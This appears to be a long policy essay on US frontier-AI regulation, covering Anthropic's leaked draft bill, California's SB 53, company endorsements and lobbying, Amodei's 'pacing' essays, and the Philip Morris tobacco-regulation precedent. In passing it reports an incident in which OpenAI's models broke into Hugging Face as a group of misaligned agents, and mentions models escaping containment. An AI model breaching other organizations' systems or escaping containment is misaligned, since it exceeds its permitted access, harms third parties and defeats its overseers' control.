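The revised FRONTIER Act no longer preempts stronger state laws, and neither do two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. In July, a bill had to include preemption to get bipartisan support. By December, all three main proposals left it out, though only the SAFE draft had a Republican backer.

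### The argument over Anthropic's draft

An Anthropic spokesperson first defended the leaked text as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A few days later Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, gave a longer answer and agreed that parts of the draft needed work. He said the draft was a translation of some of the company's published proposals, and that newer ideas, such as those in Amodei's essay on pacing AI development, weren't ready to become legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the answer and disputes it point by point.

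Bullock repeated his earlier objection to auditing without federal rules. If evaluators certify themselves, he said, they will compete to offer the "least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. Cimino said Anthropic would make it clearer that states kept an important role in setting standards for evaluators. That is a real concession, because the leaked text would have displaced state rules on outside evaluation while leaving the federal government unable to set any.

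The sharpest dispute was about blocking a model. The court would have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Hashim reports that Calvin pointed out a gap: the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. The department's whole case would be about that harm, so the gap may matter less than it seems. But the department would have to make that case itself, separately from the evaluator's findings, and the judge would not defer to it.

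Cimino replied that the power to halt a model is substantial, that Congress should guard it against abuse, and that courts already handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers this way. He added that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". Any developer could reasonably worry about abuse, and Anthropic had just had its own model blocked without a hearing. Mowshowitz also takes the worry seriously, but he thinks the comparison with workplace safety fails because a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo. He also notes that the workplace law lets the government obtain a temporary court order without notifying the company. He wants officials to be able to take a model down before arguing the case, partly because an evaluator chosen by the developer may be the government's only view of what is happening inside.

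Cimino also said that the draft did not replace the government's national security authorities or export controls. That seems to conflict with the clause barring other agencies from suspending a model, unless the clause applies only to suspensions made on certain grounds. An official who wanted to use export controls would need to know which grounds it covers.

The exchange about thresholds was the most relevant to the charge. Anthropic's draft would let a court block a model only if it posed a risk above SB 53's thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Cimino confirmed that the company took these figures from the California law. But SB 53 uses them to determine which risks a developer has to write about, while the draft uses them to determine when the government may act. If a model seemed likely to do $200 million of damage to other companies' systems, SB 53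 would let its developer leave that risk out of its framework, but wouldn't stop a court or agency from intervening under another law. If Stanciuc's summary of the draft is right, it would have left federal agencies without the power to suspend the model. Mowshowitz argues that the thresholds were always a compromise and that incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in have strengthened the case for lowering them. Legislators chose the thresholds for a reporting duty, so it would be a mistake to treat them as a considered view of when a model is too dangerous to run.

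According to Cimino, the draft still preserved whistleblower laws and left developers liable under state common law, so it contained nothing like SB 813's defence. Hashim also considers its provisions on company security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research better than those in the July bill.

### How little protection SB 53 gives

SB 53 has no compliance defence. Its duties are cumulative, so a developer that satisfies them still owes every duty it has under other laws. The closest equivalent to a presumption of conformity applies to incident reports. The state may designate a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict as its own, and a developer that follows the federal standard then counts as meeting the state's. The developer doesn't have to file the same report twice, but it still has to report.

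SB 53 preempts a small amount of local regulation. Californian cities and counties can't enforce their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk if those rules were adopted in 2025 or later, so San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, can't set up a licensing scheme for them. The state legislature can still pass a stricter law. SB 53 also doesn't raise the burden of proof for blocking a model, because it creates no power to block one and leaves the powers in other laws unchanged.

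A developer could still tell a jury that it had complied with SB 53. A good opposing lawyer would answer that the act sets no safety standard, so compliance shows only that the company wrote a plan and followed it. From 2028, the Illinois audits will give defendants slightly stronger evidence.

The documents may well be more useful to plaintiffs. A developer that has published a threshold for cyberattacks can hardly claim that it never foresaw one. If it broke a promise in its framework, it also broke SB 53, and an injured person could ask a California court to presume negligence. No court seems to have ruled on that argument, and a judge might decide that the legislature intended only the attorney general to enforce the law. Still, a cautious company lawyer would probably see the law as a new legal risk, which may help explain why business groups opposed it.

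## What it shows when AI companies endorse a rule

Anthropic's lawyers could presumably see those legal risks too, yet the company endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. A critic would say that a company in the race wouldn't support a law that slowed it down, so its support shows that the law doesn't slow the race. Brennan and colleagues were suspicious for a similar reason when Microsoft backed a facial recognition law that stopped short of a ban. How much we can infer from an endorsement depends on how often companies also endorse rules that would work against their interests, and their record since 2023 is mixed.

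### From licences to "does not slow us down"

The first prominent endorsement was of a restrictive rule. In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate subcommittee "licensing or registration requirements for development and release" of models above a capability threshold (Altman 2023, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*). He also wanted companies to have outsiders test their models before release and to publish the results. According to GeekWire, he said oversight should concentrate on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI.

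SB 1047 did not require a licence, but OpenAI opposed it. In an August letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should handle the national security questions that frontier models raise, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). He was nearly right, because although the letter objected to Californian agencies enforcing rules about weapons risks, it hardly discussed what the bill would require developers to do.

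A company can consistently want a federal licence and oppose a state law, and OpenAI backed a federal bill to support the government's AI Safety Institute. But by May 2025, OpenAI's change of position went beyond preferring federal to state regulation. Altman told another Senate hearing that month that he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and Fortune (2025) contrasted his tone with that of his earlier appearance. A licence to develop models would almost certainly slow a company down.

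Anthropic neither fully opposed nor fully endorsed SB 1047. It asked for amendments, got many of them, and told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A company representative later described "mixed feelings" about the bill to KQED.

### SB 53 and the state laws that followed

When Anthropic explained its endorsement of SB 53 on 8 September 2025, it said it preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" it had seen in SB 1047. It also said the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". A critic could cite that statement as strong evidence that the law would change little.

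But Anthropic also said in the same announcement that, without the law, developers would have growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. If so, the law would change what companies do later, even if it changed nothing on the day it took effect. Anthropic also asked for more than the bill contained, including more detail about tests and a power for regulators to update the rules, which it had no need to do if it wanted only a harmless law.

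OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, partly because it feared inconsistent rules from different states, even though the bill would probably have added little to its workload. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom that didn't name the bill, OpenAI's head of global affairs asked California to treat a developer as compliant once it signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025). He pointed out that the Code already created requirements similar to many that California was considering. OpenAI had announced a week before the letter that it would sign the Code.

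Meta also lobbied against the bill, then called the signed law a positive step. Google and Meta left most of the public argument to trade associations, and they have said less about the New York and Illinois acts than OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI supported both acts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, although they are stricter than SB 53. Anthropic also supported the New York act. OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism", meaning that compatible state laws gradually become a national standard while Congress argues.

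### The money spent against state rules

Some of the industry's investors and executives have spent heavily to stop states from passing AI laws. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political action committees with more than $100 million pledged. The network advocates one national framework instead of separate state rules. When Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress, the network made him its first target. Meta set up its own committees and pledged tens of millions of dollars to state races.

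Anthropic has spent on the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic employees have also given more than $64,000 to candidates and committees in Massachusetts while legislators there considered AI safety rules (Beale, 2026, *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*). Employees' donations, like Brockman's, don't necessarily reflect company policy.

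Leading the Future's opening commitments were at least a hundred times the largest fine that SB 53 allows for a single violation. Its donors also worry about state laws on other subjects, so we can't attribute all of this money to frontier safety rules. But they are unlikely to spend so much just to avoid filing a few reports. They probably expect modest state rules to lead to more expensive ones. If incremental rules reliably protected the industry from restriction, as the charge claims, the industry's investors should have welcomed them.

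Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, thinks companies have both sought and resisted regulation. In August 2026, he noted that some of those now asking for it had tried to overturn most state AI laws less than a year before. "You can't complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails," he wrote, as quoted by The Next Web.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger SB 53

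On 21 August 2026, about a month after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The law hadn't required OpenAI to disclose the break-in. The company wanted developers to monitor models for signs of serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. It defined serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information.

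The amendment OpenAI requested would have placed some burden on the company. OpenAI said its own new security measures had required "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). But OpenAI was already bearing this burden, so the amendment would mainly have imposed it on rivals too.

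Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" around OpenAI because smaller developers would struggle to afford them, though he accepted that the protections might also be needed. SB 53's exemption of smaller companies from its main duties weakens this objection. The extra burden would fall on OpenAI's large competitors, unless the legislature extended the new duties to smaller ones.

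OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, when it was unclear whether the amendments could pass in time. Nathan Calvin of Encode welcomed it. Many policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release, and he thought it helped for them to hear this from OpenAI. But he found the company's account of its support for SB 53 "a little funny", given how it had behaved while the legislature was considering the bill.

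OpenAI kept asking for regulation in September. It supported California's two laws on AI auditors, which the trade association Business Software Alliance opposed, and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, according to Xinhua.

### Massachusetts and the Paris Call

The companies disagree most clearly about an economic development bill that the Massachusetts Senate passed in July 2026. It would make leading developers undergo an independent review of their models' catastrophic risks at least every 120 days. Unlike Illinois's auditors, the reviewers would judge the danger for themselves. The findings would be public, but the state couldn't use them to halt development, according to Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*.

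Anthropic calls the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI wants the state to follow Illinois instead, and The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Google sides with OpenAI. Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, told Ryan that Illinois's audit is like a yearly car inspection, while the Massachusetts review would be like taking the engine apart and putting it back together. OpenAI says the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people. The state couldn't use a bad review to block a model, so it isn't obvious why the reviews would cause delays, though preparing for them three times a year would take up staff and computing power.

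The bill may never become law. The Massachusetts House passed a version without the AI provisions, and negotiators from the two chambers had not agreed on a text by early December. The bill lapses if they don't finish by 5 January, according to Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with eight other companies and six countries. Google and Meta did not sign. The signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Two companies that disagree about independent reviews every 120 days could both accept that wording. We can therefore infer little from a signature about which rules either company would tolerate.

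### Amodei's case for slowing down

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has gone further than his company's endorsements of state laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he complained that policy moves far too slowly for the technology. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he called for mandatory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and for giving the government power to block dangerous models.

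*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that developers must slow down because AI had begun to speed up AI development and the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a group of misaligned agents could behave. Amodei thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. Current models reveal far more, so he thinks even an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments to help the industry limit its pace, and the United States to seek coordination with China. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

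On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay, give the details:

1. A company would assess the risks whenever it began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
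2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models. The government could block a release, internal use or training if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access.
4. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
5. The law would limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry, for instance by blocking models whose safety and security had not kept up.

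The second, fourth and fifth principles are restrictive. Amodei still rejects a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability. He therefore rejects two of the main ways a modest law could shield developers.

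He also described what Anthropic was doing without a law requiring it. The company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model to make later ones more capable. "A six-week delay is very substantial," he wrote, in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company would extend the delay if necessary. Parekh adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work and had paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

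The most direct attack on the first essay is *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* by the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026). Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but says that the proposals "all benefit Anthropic", since they would make everyone adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. He also notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing. He asks who would pay embedded evaluators. He says that if they earn far less than the engineers beside them, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and if the industry's investors fund high salaries, they won't be independent. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron.

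Karpf's doubts about evaluators seem right for any scheme that the company can end. They don't apply as well to the second essay, where Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". The waiting period also counts against the claim that every proposal benefits Anthropic, because Anthropic was ahead when Karpf wrote, and a wait that begins when a company advances the frontier would restrict the leader first and give its rivals time to catch up.

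Others thought that Amodei had offered too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the race to driving at 90 km/h in fog near the Grand Canyon. He first took Amodei to be proposing 50 km/h, though he thought the driver ought to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he revised the figure to 85 km/h. He supposes that once models start to improve themselves, they might need six more generations to reach a critical level. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 84 days in total, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would add about 12 to 18 months, so the proposed law is much more serious than the experiment.

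Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about liability and state law but objects to the strategy behind the essays. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's good practices attract staff and customers, and competitors copy them. As Amodei admits, this works best when Anthropic leads, and leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's best practices are still badly inadequate, so he doesn't consider them worth the extra speed.

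### Five reasons to endorse a rule

A company might endorse a rule for at least five reasons, and several may apply at once.

| Why the company endorses the rule | What we would expect to see | A case that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| It changes nothing | The company already complies, and its release dates stay the same | Anthropic on SB 53 |
| It burdens rivals more | The company asks for duties whose cost it has already paid | OpenAI on monitoring models in training |
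| It heads off something stricter | Support appears when a stricter bill is close to passing and fades when that bill dies | OpenAI holding up Illinois's law as a model for Massachusetts |
| It improves the company's reputation | Support follows a scandal, or is warmer in public than in private | The signatures on the Paris Call |
| The company wants it | The company accepts the cost before it has to, and supports amendments that would hurt it | Anthropic on embedded evaluators |

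In most of these cases, the company's motives are unclear. OpenAI's request to amend SB 53 followed an embarrassing incident, would have imposed costs on rivals, and may have been sincere. Anthropic may support the Massachusetts bill because it believes in independent review, or because it expects to cope with reviewers better than Google or OpenAI would. Philip Morris's motives for supporting FDA regulation of tobacco are also hard to judge, although historians can read that company's internal documents.

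Private records would best distinguish the motives. If a company praises a bill in public while its lobbyists ask legislators to weaken it, the endorsement is probably for show. Leaks occasionally allow this comparison. A draft bill Anthropic circulated privately let the government block a model only through a court. Six weeks later, Amodei asked for blocking decisions under a "well-defined administrative process". The change may reflect the criticism that followed the leak, or Anthropic may have asked for less in private because it thought Congress would accept less.

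A company that wants to burden small competitors would have reason to oppose rules that exempt them. Anthropic's representative told KQED that SB 53 struck a good balance partly because it distinguished large companies from small ones. He added that Anthropic didn't want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of" it. His support for the distinction is evidence against the idea that Anthropic was trying to burden start-ups, but his remark about being accused also shows that the company was thinking about its reputation.

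A voluntary sacrifice seems like good evidence that a company wants a rule, provided the company really loses something by it. Anthropic's delay uses up part of a lead the company values. However, its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to Parekh, citing Reuters. One morning's price doesn't show that slowing down is profitable, but investors evidently didn't treat the delay as a serious loss.

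### How far an endorsement should change our minds

Suppose we know nothing about a rule and think it equally likely to be harmless to racing or costly to it. By "harmless to racing" we mean only that the rule wouldn't slow developers down. If companies endorse 80% of harmless rules and 20% of costly ones, the probability that an endorsed rule is harmless is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%.

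That is a big change from 50%. But if companies endorse 50% of harmless rules and 30% of costly ones, the answer is

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 62.5%.

The second pair of figures is probably closer to how these companies behave. OpenAI and Meta lobbied against SB 53, which is about as mild as a frontier safety law can be, so it isn't true that companies endorse nearly every harmless rule. They also say surprisingly often that they would accept burdensome rules, such as licences and speed limits.

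An endorsement matters less when we can judge the rule directly. Someone who has read SB 53 might already be 95% sure that it won't slow anyone down. Even with the more favourable figures, Anthropic's support raises this only to about 99%. Critics who cite the endorsement as evidence against SB 53 therefore add very little to what they can learn from reading the bill. Endorsements are more useful for long bills whose effects are hard to predict.

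Disagreement among companies can be more informative than an endorsement. Suppose that Anthropic endorses 50% of rules that are harmless to developers and 30% of those that burden them, while OpenAI endorses 80% and 20%. Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts bill multiplies the odds that it is harmless by 0.5/0.3, or 5/3. OpenAI's refusal multiplies them by 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. Even odds therefore become 5 to 12, or about a 29% probability that the bill is harmless. On these invented figures, the split suggests that the bill would burden developers. The calculation assumes that the two decisions are independent, but they may not be, since rivals watch each other.

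Knowing for certain that a rule is harmless to racing wouldn't show that it legitimizes racing. If a state required an annual form that nobody reads, the form wouldn't slow developers, but it wouldn't reassure anyone either. For the charge to hold, the rule must also reassure people whose decisions matter and so let developers race more than they would have. If half of harmless rules did that, an endorsed rule would have a 40% chance of doing so on the first pair of figures and about 31% on the second. An endorsement might make a rule less reassuring, since many Americans told Verasight's pollsters that rules proposed by the industry mainly benefit the companies.

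### When the rule would restrict the endorser

AI companies have supported rules that would restrict them, not only harmless ones. Altman suggested a licence in 2023, and Amodei is now asking for a speed limit. Lehane has also said that a national law should contain a pause mechanism, according to The Next Web.

A company might sincerely endorse a rule for the reason Bores gave in favour of minimum standards, which is that caution puts a company at less of a disadvantage when its rivals have to be cautious too. A developer that wouldn't slow down alone could therefore support a law that slowed the whole industry. Karpf notes that Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies compete with Anthropic, both responded favourably to Amodei's first essay. A Google DeepMind employee doubted that good intentions would be enough without government intervention, asking, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down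 voluntarily?"

These endorsements still cost the companies little, because the principles they endorsed were unlikely to become law soon. If a speed limit would cost a company $1 billion and Congress has a 2% chance of passing one, the expected cost of supporting it is at most $20 million, and less if the company's support barely affects the outcome. The company's reputation, meanwhile, benefits immediately. OpenAI's record is a particular reason for caution, because it proposed a licence in 2023 and opposed a milder bill the following year.

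Anthropic's record is somewhat better. It has supported a Massachusetts bill that OpenAI says would slow releases, and it has imposed a delay on itself. But the bill gives the state no power to stop a model, and Anthropic can end its own delay at any time. Endorsing a specific bill with a blocking power that doesn't depend on a court, such as Schiff's MONITOR Act, would be much stronger evidence that Anthropic wants restriction. Anthropic will risk more by endorsing one from January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress and the bill has a better chance of passing. However, two professors interviewed by Stanton disagreed about whether Republicans would cooperate, and one of them expected President Trump to veto such a bill.

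## Tobacco: what Philip Morris gained from regulation

Lawsuits forced Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, to publish its internal papers, while AI companies' reasons for endorsing rules mostly stay private. The papers show a market leader asking for regulation partly to look legitimate, which is why critics cite tobacco more often than any other precedent for the charge. Tobacco provides two precedents, the warning-label laws of the 1960s and the 2009 act that put cigarettes under the FDA, and the older laws support the charge better.

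### A warning label in exchange for uniform rules

In 1964 a committee advising the Surgeon General concluded that smoking was dangerous enough to justify action. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, then issued a rule that would have required every pack and advertisement to disclose that smoking may cause death from cancer. Several states began work on their own rules. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992), Congress asked the FTC to wait, and in July 1965 it passed a law that adopted about half of the rule. Packs had to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette smoking may be hazardous to your health". The law barred states and federal agencies from requiring any other health statement on packs or any health statement in advertisements.

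The advertising part was due to expire in 1969. As the date approached, the FTC revived its rule, the broadcasting regulator proposed to ban cigarette commercials, and California's Senate voted to ban cigarette advertising in print and on air. Congress intervened again with a 1969 act that required the label to say that smoking "is dangerous" and banned cigarette commercials on radio and television. The act also barred states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising of correctly labelled cigarettes, which would have blocked a Californian ban.

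Twice, a modest federal law displaced stricter measures that regulators or states were preparing. This is good evidence that a weak rule can make restriction less likely. But the preemption clauses blocked those measures, and they would have worked just as well if nobody had found the label reassuring. The delay also varied, since the FTC got its warnings into print advertisements in 1972 but the limit on the states lasted for decades.

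The protection from lawsuits emerged much later. Rose Cipollone began smoking in 1942, sued three cigarette makers in 1983 and died of lung cancer the next year. A jury awarded her husband $400,000 because one of the companies, Liggett, had broken promises about safety in its early advertising. It awarded her estate nothing, because it put 80% of the responsibility on her for knowingly taking the risk. The U.S. Supreme Court later held that the 1965 act had not blocked suits for damages, but that the 1969 act had blocked some of them, because an award of damages can act as a "requirement" under state law.

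| Claim against a cigarette maker | Did the 1969 act block it? |
|---|---|
| Its advertising after 1969 should have carried more or clearer warnings | Yes |
| Its advertising played down the official warning | Yes |
| It broke an express promise that cigarettes were safe | No |
| It lied about or concealed important facts | No, unless the claim required it to disclose them in its advertising |
| It conspired with other companies to deceive the public | No |

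Only four of the nine justices drew the line there. Three thought the act blocked none of the claims, and two thought it blocked all of them.

The companies may not have planned on this protection in 1969. They had been fighting smoking lawsuits since the 1950s, and the Court noted that this seemed to be the first case in which they had used the labelling law as a defence. A clause that legislators wrote to keep labels uniform now partly protected the companies from lawsuits by injured customers. Congress could have prevented this by adding a sentence that preserved suits for damages. It expressly preserved them in 1986, when it required warnings on smokeless tobacco and stopped states from adding their own.

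### What Philip Morris wanted from the FDA

In 1996 the FDA claimed the power to regulate cigarettes. Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the agency that power. Soon afterwards Philip Morris began to campaign for a law that would let the FDA regulate cigarettes.

McDaniel and Malone's 2005 study, *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, used the company's own papers to find out why it sought regulation. Their archive searches returned more than 18,000 documents, about 3,000 of them relevant. In March 2001 Steve Parrish, the senior vice president for corporate affairs, told the board that regulation was part of a larger plan, called "Societal Alignment", to end Philip Morris's isolation by getting people to see it as a normal, legitimate corporation. Its poor image was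 hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale.

The company had evidence that the plan could work. In a national poll it commissioned that month, 50% of adults viewed Philip Morris unfavourably, but only 35% did once they knew it supported FDA regulation. In the same research, 63% agreed that FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe. In *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005), a statement from the researchers' university, UCSF, Malone cites the latter finding as a reason to be wary of any bill the company could accept.

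Philip Morris had motives besides legitimacy. It thought that some regulation was inevitable and that the Republican Congress of 2001 would write a milder law than a later Democratic one. In an internal paper from 1998, which Landman describes on the advocacy site PR Watch, a company lawyer worried that FDA authority could end in a new Prohibition. He had some reason to worry, because the FDA normally keeps a drug off the market until its maker has proved it safe, and no cigarette could pass that test. The company wanted separate rules for cigarettes.

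Philip Morris's pollsters first asked voters to choose between no further regulation of tobacco and regulation that would nearly abolish the industry. Then they offered a compromise close to the company's own position, and 70% accepted it. The company's lawyers helped draft bills that its executives declined to endorse in public. One of them told a congressman that it was "actually a good thing" for other tobacco companies to oppose the effort, since that would stop it from looking pro-tobacco. But when a Senate draft threatened the preemption clause from the 1960s, the company's chief lobbyist told the senator's staff that Philip Morris would do everything in its power to kill any bill that repealed the clause. At least in private, the company seems to have cared as much about its legal protection as about its image.

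These records are good evidence of motive, but most date from 2000 and 2001. The archive then held only 115 Philip Morris documents from 2003 and none from 2004, when the company endorsed a considerably tougher bill. The records also show what the company hoped to gain, which may differ from what it got. The fall from 50% to 35% measures what people told a pollster who had just given them the favorable news. *The Big Why* (McDaniel and Malone, 2012) concludes that the company's wider search for a social value it could claim was a failure.

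### What the 2009 act gave the company

The U.S. Congress's *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act* (2009) became law that June with Philip Morris's support. Similar bills had passed the Senate in 2004 and the House in 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009). The Act was much stricter than the law the company had asked for eight years earlier.

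| Subject | What Philip Morris wanted in 2001 | What the 2009 act provided |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings on packs | Text only, on 25% of the pack | Colour pictures and text on the top half of the front and back |
| Words such as "light" | Permission to keep using them | A ban from 2010 |
| Ingredients | No changes that would spoil the taste or eliminate nicotine | FDA power to reduce or remove harmful ingredients and to cut nicotine, though not to zero |
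| "Reduced risk" products | A test based on benefit to individual smokers | A test that also counts harm to people who might otherwise quit or never start |
| Marketing | Limits only where children would see it | Bans on most free samples, brand sponsorship and branded merchandise |
| State advertising rules | Full preemption | States may limit when, where and how companies advertise, but not what the advertisements say |

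The company did get what was probably the most important term. The act bars the FDA from banning all cigarettes or requiring that their nicotine be cut to zero, so the agency can't end the business on its own. However, the FDA had no power over cigarettes before the act, so this clause didn't take any away. Congress can still ban cigarettes, and states and towns can ban their sale.

Rivals nicknamed the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Advertising limits hurt a brand that needs to win customers more than one that already has them. The act also let cigarettes already on sale in February 2007 stay on the market, while newer products need the FDA's permission. A 2008 version of the bill had a section headed "Tobacco industry concentration" that the final act lacks. Reynolds and Lorillard, two of Philip Morris's largest competitors, sued within ten weeks to overturn the marketing rules, and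 Philip Morris didn't join them. Marlboro's share of the American market was about 42% in both 2009 and 2023. That fits the rivals' complaint, though Marlboro had led the market for decades and might have held its position anyway.

The FDA has used its new powers slowly. The act banned fruit, sweet and spice flavours in cigarettes within three months but left out menthol, by far the most popular flavour. The agency's scientific advisers concluded in 2011 that removing menthol would benefit public health. The FDA proposed a ban in 2022, and the government withdrew the proposal in January 2025. A divided appeals panel struck down the agency's first set of picture warnings in a case that Reynolds led, according to the FDA's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2012). Philip Morris's competitors paid for the lawsuit, and for years afterwards the company had the text-only packs it had wanted.

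### Whether FDA regulation reassures smokers

Congress foresaw that people might take regulation as approval. It wrote in the act's findings that consumers are "likely to be confused and misled" if a manufacturer implies that the FDA has approved or inspected a tobacco product. The act therefore bars a company from suggesting to consumers that the agency has approved or endorsed its product or considers it safe. A company also may not suggest that a cigarette is less harmful because the FDA regulates it or because it meets the agency's standards.

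A district judge struck the clause down as a violation of free speech. The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Discount Tobacco City & Lottery v. USA* (2012) and upheld most of the marketing rules, but not the one limiting most advertisements to black text on white. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2013, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Discount Tobacco City & Lottery v. United States of America*. So American law can stop a company from advertising its compliance as proof of safety.

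The clause covers only statements "directed to consumers" on labels, in advertising or through the media. A cigarette company can still tell a judge or a legislator in private that FDA oversight has made it responsible. This gap matters for AI because the charge that incremental regulation legitimizes frontier racing is most plausible for audiences like these.

The best available survey of smokers from the time of the act, *Smokers' reactions to FDA regulation of tobacco products* (Fix, O'Connor and colleagues, 2011), gives mixed evidence. It interviewed 678 Americans who smoked at least ten cigarettes a day, between November 2009 and January 2010. Only 28% had heard of the new law. When asked whether government regulation would suggest that tobacco products were more harmful than they had thought, 43% said yes and 52% said no. Only 26% thought that rules could make smoking less harmful.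 These answers suggest that regulation was more likely to alarm smokers than to reassure them.

Yet 43% also believed that the government had evaluated their current brand, and another 26% didn't know. Few of these smokers could have got the idea from the 2009 act, since most had never heard of it. As with dietary supplements, people seem to assume that someone has checked a product that is sold legally.

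Fix and colleagues did not report whether smokers who believed in FDA oversight thought their cigarettes less dangerous than other smokers did, so the survey leaves the most important question open. A later experiment, *Information to Improve Public Perceptions of the Food and Drug Administration*, found that reading a short statement about the agency's role slightly improved both smokers' and non-smokers' opinions of the agency. A better opinion of the regulator could lead to a better opinion of the product, but the two are different. The company's own 63% is weaker evidence than it looks, because those people were predicting what others would believe, and people often expect others to be more gullible than themselves.

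### Smoking and lawsuits after 2009

Adult smoking fell faster after the act than before it, whereas we might expect a slower decline if the act had made cigarettes respectable. In the government's National Health Interview Survey, the share of adults who smoked fell from 24.7% in 1997 to 20.6% in 2009, about a third of a point a year, and then to 14.0% in 2019, about two-thirds of a point a year. The share of high school students who had smoked in the past month fell from 36.4% to 19.5% and then to 6.0% over the same periods, roughly 1.4 points a year both before and after the act.

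Very little of this decline in smoking can be confidently credited to the act. The federal cigarette tax rose by 62 cents a pack in April 2009, two months before the act became law, and e-cigarettes spread over the following decade. States also raised their own taxes and banned smoking in more places. The act did remove most flavoured cigarettes and the word "light" from shops, but only a careful comparison could show how many people stopped smoking as a result. Because smoking fell, any reassurance the act gave must have been too weak to outweigh everything else that was reducing smoking, though it may still have had a small effect.

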